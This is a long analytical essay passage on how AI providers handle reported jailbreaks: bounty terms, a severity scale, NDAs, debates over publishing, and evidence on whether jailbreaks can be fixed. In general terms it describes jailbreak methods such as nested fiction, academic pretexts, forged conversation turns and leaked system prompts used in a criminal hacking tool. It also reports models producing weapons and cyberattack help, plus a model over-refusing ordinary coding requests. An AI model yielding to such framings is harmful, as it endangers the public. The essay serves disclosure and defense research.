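Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives the people it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by its latest classifiers. It pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate.

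Barton-Cooper and Gleave say both bounties also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms concentrate on biology. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, like the one Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, might not qualify for either bounty.

These exceptions are consistent with the reasons for excluding other jailbreaks. A universal biological jailbreak could endanger people far outside the user's session, and it must work reliably to qualify for a bounty. Because the bounties test a provider's defenses against a known set of questions, the provider can also check whether a change has worked. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without a legitimate and well-paid channel, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

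Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 works on quite different terms.

| | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, biological | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Payment | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, with smaller discretionary awards for partial success | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | None |
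| What the finder may publish | NDA required; in the GPT-5.5 round it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications | The program's existence and the finder's own participation; anything else needs consent | The findings, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
| Whether the finder may tell other providers | No stated exception to the NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes |

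The restrictions on Anthropic's biological bounty bind only the participant. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever the participant submits, indefinitely.

Anthropic promises in its security bounty never to stop someone who finds a software flaw from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it also asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company. But someone who finds a biological jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty for such jailbreaks needs Anthropic's permission to tell other providers, even though those providers may have a more urgent need to know.

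Anthropic's biological and cyber programs may differ because of the kind of harm involved as well as outside pressure. If a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's maker can patch it, but nobody can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen. That difference would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret for a long time, but it doesn't explain why a finder can't say, after a fix, that a jailbreak existed.

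None of the changes since August 2026 affects these terms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that the company was working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks and would investigate new findings around the clock. Anthropic had already promised in June to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours.

In November OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws. An exceptional critical flaw can now earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The $100,000 alone is twice what OpenAI offers for a universal biological jailbreak. Neither announcement loosened an NDA or opened a public bounty to jailbreaks.

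### How Anthropic scores a cyber jailbreak

A provider that accepts jailbreak reports has to decide which ones are urgent. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

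The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones, the score is lower.
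- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, assuming the attacker already knows the technique.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

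The scorer adds the four together to get a provisional level, which Anthropic may then raise but not lower. Anthropic might raise it because one answer is alarming enough by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed problem.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used logging software.

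Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell, and no other tool could have found it. The capability gain would have been large, so the scorer would have gone on to the other three scores and added them up. If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth score would have been 0. But Anthropic could still have raised the final level, because its listed reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

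Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model into finding the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, even if the jailbreak works on the first try and anyone can find it online. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers have better tools than they did in 2021.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. It is less useful as a warning, because a technique that unlocks nothing new on today's model might unlock a great deal on a stronger model with similar safeguards. Delay can also benefit the provider, because if other companies' models catch up before the provider reads a report, the reported technique will get a lower score for capability gain.

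The finder may struggle to prove that a jailbreak provides a large gain, since that means showing that no other available tool can do the same. Disproving a large gain is easier. When Anthropic examined the reported jailbreak that led to the government's intervention, it gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. A finder could run a similar comparison on public models before sending a report, which would at least anticipate the most obvious objection.

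A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Its total is therefore lower if the finder reports it privately than if they post it online. Anthropic proposes to base its response on the scale, so a finder who reports privately could wait longer.

There is a good argument for this, since attackers can use public jailbreaks immediately, and a team that can't fix everything at once should probably fix those first. Keeping a jailbreak private lowers only one of the four scores, so a broad jailbreak that gives expert-level help should still rank high. Anthropic can also raise the level if it thinks the total is too low.

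A finder's silence doesn't stop anyone else from discovering the same technique. Anthropic partly accounts for this by giving the full score to a jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public. If a trusted reporter submits such a jailbreak privately, it is unclear which score applies, because the draft supports either one. A finder whose report gets no response could also reasonably conclude that publishing the jailbreak would move the report up the queue. Anthropic could avoid creating that incentive by scoring only how easily a stranger could find the technique, regardless of what the reporter does with it. No public record shows whether keeping a jailbreak private has delayed a response.

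### NDAs, grading and feedback buttons

Most criticism of the biological bounties concerns their NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder who publishes too early could help someone cause serious harm, but they object that the NDAs have no end date and seem to prevent finders from warning other providers or governments. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign such an NDA, especially when they may not get paid.

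Providers have reasonable grounds for some secrecy. If Anthropic's test questions became public, people could prepare answers to them or learn which biological details the company considers most dangerous. Details of the classifiers would also help attackers. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. Providers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement to share information between companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though outsiders can't tell how much they use it.

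A narrower NDA could meet most of these concerns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have it cover full prompts and harmful answers but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let finders notify governments and other affected providers. A company can at least set itself a target for ending confidentiality, as OpenAI did in its 2025 rules for software flaws. Finders had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

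Grading causes a different sort of mistrust. Anthropic decides what counts as substantial harmful information at its sole discretion, using a rubric it doesn't publish. Providers want to advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a reason to mark down a successful jailbreak. Some users of the online forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty who had signed its NDA could do nothing if OpenAI rejected their submission.

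A provider could reply that a detailed biological rubric would tell an attacker which missing pieces matter most, and that few outsiders are qualified to apply it. OpenAI's challenge is also less subjective than it may appear, since participants can see whether the model answered all five questions, though they could still dispute whether an answer was good enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an appeal to an independent expert, which wouldn't require the provider to publish anything dangerous. They also want providers to publish a rubric that experts could use, and they welcome the CJS scale as a start. But the scale covers only cyberattacks, and the provider still assigns the scores, so the rule against lowering a total doesn't help if those scores were too low.

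Relying on feedback buttons is the easiest of these problems to fix. A button beside an answer can work well for collecting large numbers of ordinary complaints, especially if it captures the conversation that produced the answer. It also suits Google's view of jailbreaks as a long-term problem for the people who train its models. But it can't replace a proper report of a universal jailbreak. Google could keep its bounty closed to jailbreaks and add an unpaid form or a monitored email address, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

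### Does fear of liability reward silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of negligence suits partly explains why providers don't reply. A written reply confirming a jailbreak would help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it. A company that never replies could say it had not verified the problem, and its lawyers might prefer that.

The evidence for this hypothesis about motive is indirect. The legal scholars who raised the worry in 2024 described an incentive, but that doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash. The episode shows that OpenAI cared about liability, as almost any large company would, but not that this concern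 affected how it handled any report.

Some of what providers do is evidence against the hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to send them jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record they should avoid if the hypothesis is right. OpenAI's support staff also told Rivasseau in writing that they had passed on the findings. These examples are weaker evidence about companies such as SpaceXAI that offer no bounty for jailbreaks, and an NDA at least keeps the records out of public view.

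Silence is also legally risky. The finder has a copy of the email, and a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company received a detailed warning and did nothing. A cautious lawyer might well advise the company to investigate and fix the problem while saying as little as possible to the finder.

Fear of liability may explain some of the silence, but so far there is less evidence for it than for the reasons providers give for sending jailbreaks elsewhere. Internal messages or legal advice against acknowledging reports would be much stronger evidence, and a lawsuit might one day reveal them. Researchers could also check whether providers become more responsive in places that protect companies that investigate reports in good faith.

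## Three answers from researchers: publish after a deadline, publish at once, or withhold

A finder who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing has to decide whether to publish it. Some researchers think the finder should wait for a fixed period and then publish. Some members of the jailbreaking community would publish immediately, without contacting the provider. A more cautious group would keep the most dangerous jailbreaks private however long the provider stays silent. Their values differ somewhat, but much of their disagreement is about facts: whether providers can fix jailbreaks, whether publicity makes them try, whether published details help attackers, and whether anyone besides the provider can act on a private warning.

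### Waiting, then publishing

In 2025, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarize the case for it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They write that many researchers who find flaws never report them, and that others tell only one developer when other developers' models have the same flaw.

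The proposal starts with a standard form on which a finder would record the system and the time, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the finder would also state how often the bad answers appear. This would help with jailbreaks in particular, because a provider's engineer who tries a prompt once and gets a refusal might otherwise close the report, even if the prompt works one time in three.

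Providers would open programs that cover safety flaws as well as security flaws, which should bring many jailbreaks into scope. They would offer a safe harbor to researchers who follow the rules. They would also replace the bare email address with an interface that lets finders stay anonymous and still discuss the fix. People from 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, helped write the paper. Google has since kept jailbreaks out of its bounty, so its employees' support evidently didn't commit the company.

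Longpre and Appel propose an independent center that would pass each report to every affected company and, for sensitive flaws, set the publication date. They don't say what a finder should do if the provider never replies, but companies that needed more time could ask the center for an extension, so a company that never replied would presumably not get one. Without such a center, the finder has to choose the date and defend it alone.

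Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closer to a rule. They propose a narrower NDA that would let the finder speak after an agreed period, even without a fix, so a provider couldn't prolong the silence by doing nothing. They don't say how long the period should be, although they speak approvingly of older embargoes of "a few months". They also don't directly address providers that never answer. Their rule is for finders who have joined a provider's program and signed its NDA, so they already have someone to talk to.

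The rule also releases less than a software deadline does. The finder can eventually disclose that the jailbreak exists but not how it works, and the full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave fear that attackers would use a powerful jailbreak before the provider had patched it, and that objection applies for as long as the jailbreak remains unpatched.

This position depends most on the claim that publicity pushes providers to act. In software, publication also helps the people at risk. A network administrator who reads about an unpatched flaw can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine. People endangered by a weapons jailbreak have no similar way to protect themselves. A business that uses the model could add its own filter or change suppliers, but it was probably never the target. So if a general announcement fails to embarrass the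 provider into acting, a deadline achieves much less for a jailbreak than for a software flaw.

Waiting also makes little sense if the provider can't fix the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but the best-known advocate of immediate publication thinks trying to fix jailbreaks is close to pointless.

### Publishing on the first day

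Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, publishes jailbreaks on X, often very soon after a model comes out. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of models that anyone can download, and invited researchers to report new risks in a $500,000 challenge. Within about a day, Pliny announced that the models had given answers about illegal drugs, a nerve agent and malware. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) noted that Pliny did this publicly instead of submitting the findings privately to OpenAI.

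Immediate publication is easiest to defend for an open-weight model like GPT-OSS. OpenAI could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, so an embargo would have done little for anyone using them. OpenAI had also said that GPT-OSS performed about as well as its o4-mini model in standard tests of resistance to jailbreaks, and Pliny's post gave the public a quick, unscientific check on how much those results meant. A private report could still have helped OpenAI with its next model.

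Pliny's own argument covers every model, including those available only through a provider. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" and hoped jailbreaks would make people aware of what current AI can really do. Pliny also thinks that safeguards deprive ordinary users of useful things, such as humor, songs and medical or financial analysis, and that removing the safeguards would serve transparency and freedom of information. Pliny has personal motives too, including an intense dislike of being told no and the enjoyment of beating companies that have far more money and staff.

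On Latent Space's December 2025 podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny and a fellow guest, John V, dismissed guardrails as "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. They argued that locking down one company's model is futile when open models are close behind, and that real safety work takes place in the physical world. Pliny had also stayed out of a $30,000 Anthropic jailbreak bounty. The podcast's notes on the dispute over that bounty mention interface bugs, faulty judging, changing criteria and a demand for open data.

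On this view, a provider's silence doesn't matter, because the finder never needed a reply to publish. If safeguards don't work, publishing a jailbreak takes no real protection away from anyone. It also corrects the false belief that the safeguards work, which customers and governments might otherwise rely on.

Researchers can measure how well safeguards work, and the results now vary enormously between companies. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But 0DIN, which sells a service for detecting flaws in AI models, reports in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that 11 jailbreaks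 from its catalogue worked on Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended access and cut the test short, though 130 had worked on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

These results make it hard to accept "fruitless" as a description of every provider's safeguards, though they don't refute Pliny, who isn't limited to documented techniques. A safeguard that stops easy, familiar attacks has some value even if an expert can get round it.

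In a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), Matthias Urlichs took this further. He argued that Pliny's success meant little because it had apparently required a whole toolbox of tricks and experience that almost no other user has. If so, the safeguard stopped nearly everyone until somebody posted a finished prompt. Publishing the method would then give attackers an ability they lacked, and Pliny's argument depends on it not doing so.

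### The Fable 5 claim

Schneier presented the jailbreak as fact in his headline, but Anthropic disputes it. Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" the model using several AI agents. The post included screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider gives a model before the user types anything.

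Anthropic replied in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse run separately, and Anthropic said Pliny had not defeated them. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

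Both sides could be right. Pliny may have got past the refusal training but not the classifiers. Wei and colleagues would have counted that as a successful attack if the answers were on topic. Anthropic uses "jailbreak" only for something that gives meaningful help with, say, a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Fable 5 also passes requests in sensitive areas to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which could explain how another model's answers ended up in the screenshots even if Pliny was honest. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's review of its usage data, and a screenshot doesn't show whether an answer would work.

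The episode somewhat supports the idea that publicity gets a provider's attention. Anthropic responded in detail within days of Pliny's post, while Rivasseau's two emails to the company that spring had brought no useful reply. But Anthropic gave its response to a journalist, and the response only explained why there was nothing to fix.

Pliny's widely reported jailbreak probably had less to do with the suspension of Fable 5 than 0DIN suggested when it linked the two. Anthropic withdrew the model after the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June. Anthropic says the directive came after the government learned of a separate report, in which Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic was in a good position to know, because it worked with both the government and Amazon on the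 review.

The leaked system prompt may have contributed to a hacking tool. By 21 June, less than two weeks after Fable 5 came out, a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim was advertising an automated hacking tool built around jailbroken Claude models. Trim said that one of the tool's main prompts derived from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks, who found the advertisement, explained that an attacker who has the exact wording of such instructions can work around each clause instead of guessing.

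Nobody has shown that Trim used the text Pliny posted, and Trim had been sharing jailbreak methods since March, so the tool might have appeared anyway. Criminals also have reason to exaggerate what they used to build their tools. The case still counts against the assumption that attackers already have everything they need, since Trim thought a fresh leak was worth advertising.

### When the technique is already known

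A finder need not believe that safeguards are useless to publish without telling the provider. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 using another model trained to write attacks, which had up to ten attempts in each conversation. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first attempt. The successful attacks presented a harmful request as legitimate work, such as academic research or security training. Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three companies before publishing, because such framings were already widely known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability.

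If the whole field has known about a technique for years, an embargo keeps nothing secret, and a report might only give companies one more message to process. The harms were also fairly ordinary. The attacks that worked produced a phishing email, a script for flooding a website with traffic and two fake academic abstracts, so asking three companies to investigate them under embargo would have been excessive.

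But Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts, saying they could help attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the decision not to notify anyone, because wording that would help attackers would probably help the providers too. Anthropic surely knew that academic framing sometimes works, but it may not have known that one particular version got full compliance from Claude Opus 4.6 on the first try. The study ran only one conversation for each task on each model, so Owiredu-Ashley couldn't say how reliable the prompts were. With the prompts, the providers could easily have found out.

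The paper also announces the release of the attack-writing model. Releasing a model that can write new prompts of the same kind undoes part of the benefit of withholding the old ones.

The argument for not notifying a provider therefore holds only if the provider already knows the general technique and would gain nothing from learning that it still works on the current model. The second condition is doubtful, because providers often can't tell which of many known techniques their latest safeguards fail to block.

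### Withholding past the deadline

Barton-Cooper also found a jailbreak made entirely of known techniques, but took nearly the opposite approach. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (2026) describes how Barton-Cooper discovered in September 2025 that a prompt written to generate training data for a safety project could, after a few hours' work, extract answers to almost any forbidden request. Barton-Cooper began reporting it to providers that month and published the results the following summer, with a very general description of the method and a statement that the full prompt would stay private.

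The stakes explain most of the difference from *ADVERSA*. Barton-Cooper tested the prompt on 23 models with 179 requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. On the nine most vulnerable models, 84% to 100% of the answers got a perfect score for specific, convincing compliance. Another language model assigned the scores and might have mistaken confident nonsense for real help, so an expert biologist at the biosecurity organization SecureBio reviewed some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok. The biologist found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong but gave extensive, actionable detail on topics with a particularly high risk of misuse.

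Biosecurity researchers have long argued over whether to publish such material. They often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. In 2011 two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and a US advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the methods. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year. People disagreed about whether the methods would help public health more than they would help an attacker. Nobody proposed a deadline for publication, because a pathogen is just as dangerous after 90 days.

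A jailbreak differs in that the prompt is dangerous only while it works, so a provider can make it harmless by improving the model's safeguards. The harmful answers it produced stay dangerous afterwards. A finder who follows biosecurity reasoning would therefore keep those answers secret permanently, but would have little reason to hide the prompt once every affected provider had blocked it. If a provider did not respond, the finder would keep the prompt private too.

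Waiting until every affected provider has fixed the problem is a demanding condition. Barton-Cooper reports that some developers fixed it while others went on releasing new models without addressing it. If the prompt were published as soon as the first provider had finished, attackers could use it on the models that were still vulnerable. It is therefore not safe to release until the slowest company has fixed its models. A prompt that works on downloadable models never becomes safe to release, and this one worked almost every time on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and on the DeepSeek models that Barton-Cooper tested.

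The fact that no fix is possible is a weaker reason for secrecy than it sounds, though. Van hamme observed that attackers can already download models without safeguards. A jailbreak for a downloadable model therefore adds little to what they have. Secrecy protects more when the prompt also works on a stronger model available only through its provider, as this prompt did.

Barton-Cooper withheld the prompt but still put pressure on the companies. The post names the vulnerable models and gives the jailbreak's success rate on each, so customers and officials can see which companies are behind. Barton-Cooper worried that these figures would direct attackers to the easiest targets, but decided that defenders and the public needed to know. Affected companies can ask for the prompt, and AI safety institutes can apply for an unredacted version of the post.

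SpaceXAI, which had sent only an automatic reply to Barton-Cooper's email, may have acted without saying so. Its Grok 4 was among the models that failed most reliably in the autumn of 2025, but Grok models resisted the same prompt much better when Barton-Cooper tried it again later. Barton-Cooper doesn't know whether the company fixed this jailbreak or improved its safeguards in general. The improvement seems to predate the public post, so it isn't evidence that publishing prompted the company to act.

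Secrecy also fails if other people soon find the same weakness. Shortly after Barton-Cooper's discovery, Pliny posted an independently developed jailbreak for GPT-5.2 that relied on a similar pretext. Barton-Cooper takes this as a sign that attackers would naturally find this weakness.

The case for withholding a jailbreak from the public indefinitely is therefore much stronger if someone other than the provider can act on a private warning. A government can restrict the model, and other companies can protect their own. If neither will act, withholding the jailbreak stops the finder's copy from spreading but leaves the model as vulnerable as before. The US government's action over Fable 5 shows that officials can move quickly once a report reaches them. But the response was blunt, since by Anthropic's account the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get from weaker models.

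## Whether a reported jailbreak can be fixed

A private report helps only if the provider can do something with it. OpenAI and Google have argued that nobody can fix jailbreaks one at a time like ordinary bugs, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies usually can once they know about them. Part of the trouble is that "fixed" can mean four different things:

- The provider blocks the exact prompt in the report. Someone who changes a few words may still get through.
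- The provider blocks close variants, such as the same trick in new wording or aimed at another forbidden topic.
- The provider blocks the whole class, so that no prompt built on the same idea works.
- The provider can't block every attempt, but it detects people using the jailbreak and cuts them off before they get much out of it.

A provider can truthfully call a jailbreak fixed in one of these senses while the finder, testing for another, gets forbidden answers all afternoon.

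### Training a filter on one example

A provider can block an exact prompt with little more than a text search, but using one reported prompt to block its variants is harder. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a provider can do it. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, assumed that no model would resist every jailbreak and studied how well a provider could react to new ones.

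The researchers took six published jailbreak strategies and gave the defender as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, keeping the style of the example but changing the harmful goal. They used these imitations and harmless queries to retrain a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the main model. They tested the filter on new attacks that used the same strategies and on variants absent from its training data, such as a request written in a different code.

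With one example per strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate of the fresh attacks by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over three models. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks across both sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. A simpler defense, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on the fresh attacks but lost much more of its effect on the variants, as one would expect of a defense that looks for particular wording.

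The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. This result makes the filter look a little better than it is, because the researchers drew the harmless queries for training and testing from the same collection.

The three models are now obsolete. A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the variants themselves, while a real attacker can keep probing the updated filter until something works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the defense operates might design attacks that evade it. They also think rapid response suits harms that need a long series of exchanges with the model. If one answer is enough to cause a disaster, the provider may learn of the jailbreak too late.

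The method depends on hearing about jailbreaks early, so the researchers recommend disclosure programs and bounties. The provider best able to fix jailbreaks this way therefore has the most to lose by not reading reports.

Reports can also be dangerous to the provider. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines an attacker who submits genuine jailbreaks altered to corrupt the filter's training data. Each jailbreak must still work, or the system would discard it. A provider that retrains automatically on every report is vulnerable to this, so it has good reason to have someone check reports first, even though checking takes some of the time that rapid response is meant to save.

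### What classifiers have achieved, and at what price

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, and nobody got answers to more than five of ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then tried 10,000 jailbreaks written by a language model, and the classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

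Those results didn't mean that the classifiers would stop every technique. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) reported very high success rates against leading systems, including Anthropic's classifiers, using a family of disguises that can be extended indefinitely. The researchers also devised patches for some of the disguises.

Anthropic's June 2026 fix to Claude Fable 5, made after a report from Amazon, is the best-documented repair of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found them extremely strong both times. But Anthropic hasn't said how much it varied the technique in its own test. Blocking 99% of near copies of Amazon's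 prompts would be a much smaller achievement than blocking 99% of attempts by people trying to get around the new classifier.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris confirmed that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code. Programmers often ask for the same thing, so it is hard to block these requests from attackers without also blocking some legitimate ones.

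Fable 5 was already cautious before this change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it fell back to Opus 4.8 100% of the time.

A provider can therefore often fix a jailbreak by accepting more false alarms. This is probably worthwhile for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, but clearly not for one that produces rude poems. A provider that calls the second kind unfixable may only mean that the fix would annoy too many customers.

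### Jailbreaks that depend on how the service works

Some jailbreaks exploit the software around the model, and these are the easiest to fix for good. Microsoft (2025) described one in which the attacker forges part of the conversation so that the model appears to have already offered to help. This is possible because most providers don't store the conversation on their own servers and instead rely on the copy that the user's software sends with each message. A provider that kept its own copy would not need to rely on the user's.

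Kien Do, of the security company Trend Micro, tested a related forgery on 11 models from four providers. Every model that accepted the forged text was at least partly vulnerable, though the attack worked only 15.7% of the time on the most vulnerable, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For three of the models, the provider's interface rejected the forged text before it reached the model. Rewording the text would not have helped, since the interface no longer accepted anything in that position. Rejecting the text at the interface blocks the whole class of attack, much as a software patch would, and doesn't require anyone to judge which topics are harmful.

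### The Inception case

Most jailbreaks work through ordinary language, and the record of fixing them is less encouraging. The clearest example is a jailbreak that the researcher David Kuszmar named "Inception", which leads a model into a fictional scenario and then into a second one inside it.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) made the jailbreak public on 25 April. Almost the same wording worked on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Another researcher, Jacob Liddle, had found a second jailbreak that worked on all of them except Meta's. CERT/CC considered each low in severity on its own, but thought their reach across the industry made an attack more likely.

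CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, then listed as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. The first five had 50 days before publication, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, and X had 17.

CERT/CC wrote under the heading "Solution" that various affected companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its entries for the individual companies don't support this. The only statement is from DeepSeek. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X and didn't know whether they were affected. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on the list of affected products.

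DeepSeek's statement of 27 March doesn't describe a fix either. DeepSeek said that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and system prompt shown in the report, and that no real information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's general protection. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the same notice listed its product as affected.

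Some companies may well have changed their services and told CERT/CC informally. But readers of the notice couldn't tell which companies had acted, what they had changed or which of the four kinds of fix they had tried.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a security researcher who had worked with CERT staff on seven jailbreaks. Together, these had produced material such as drug recipes and advice on enriching uranium. Two of them, including Inception, worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in late 2026, he tried Inception on Claude again, and exactly the same prompts worked. He also says that Anthropic has not answered his messages about it.

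If he is right, Anthropic's fix was failing even in the weakest of the four senses roughly 20 months after CERT/CC's first notice. Blocking known wording is so easy that incompetence seems an unlikely explanation. "Resolved" may have meant only that someone had closed the ticket. Or Anthropic may have fixed the model it was selling at the time and then released others without checking them for the old weakness. It may also have looked at what Inception produced and decided not to block it, since it reserves the word "jailbreak" for meaningful help with serious harm. In that case the classifiers guarding against weapons might be working well, but it was misleading to tell the finder that the problem was "resolved".

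### Old attacks on new models

Old jailbreaks other than Inception have also kept working. Futurism reported that the Ben-Gurion University researchers who found providers' responses underwhelming also found that a technique discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. In December 2025, Young (*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*) reran a published multi-message attack, which succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against six of the ten leading models he tested.

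Unit 42, a team of security researchers at Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 AI products and found that some other well-known older attacks now worked less often. One technique for extracting training data still worked on only one product. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had patched many old jailbreaks of ChatGPT, though researchers kept finding new ones. It also reported that a well-known old jailbreak still worked on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, so fixes evidently don't spread from one company to another automatically.

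*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the broadest recent measurement, tested many systems against a set of known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with the attacks. Three systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to plain requests, so a provider can apparently make a model resist a whole collection of published jailbreaks.

One of those three was Kimi K2.6, which Mindgard had jailbroken in July 2026. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, and the version that MLCommons tested may have had different safeguards. But a model can apparently resist the attacks in a benchmark and fail against one that the benchmark doesn't include, so a good benchmark score is not an adequate answer to a specific report.

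### Why a weaker filter must leave gaps

Some researchers argue that no provider can ever finish fixing jailbreaks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains their most precise argument, which is about filters.

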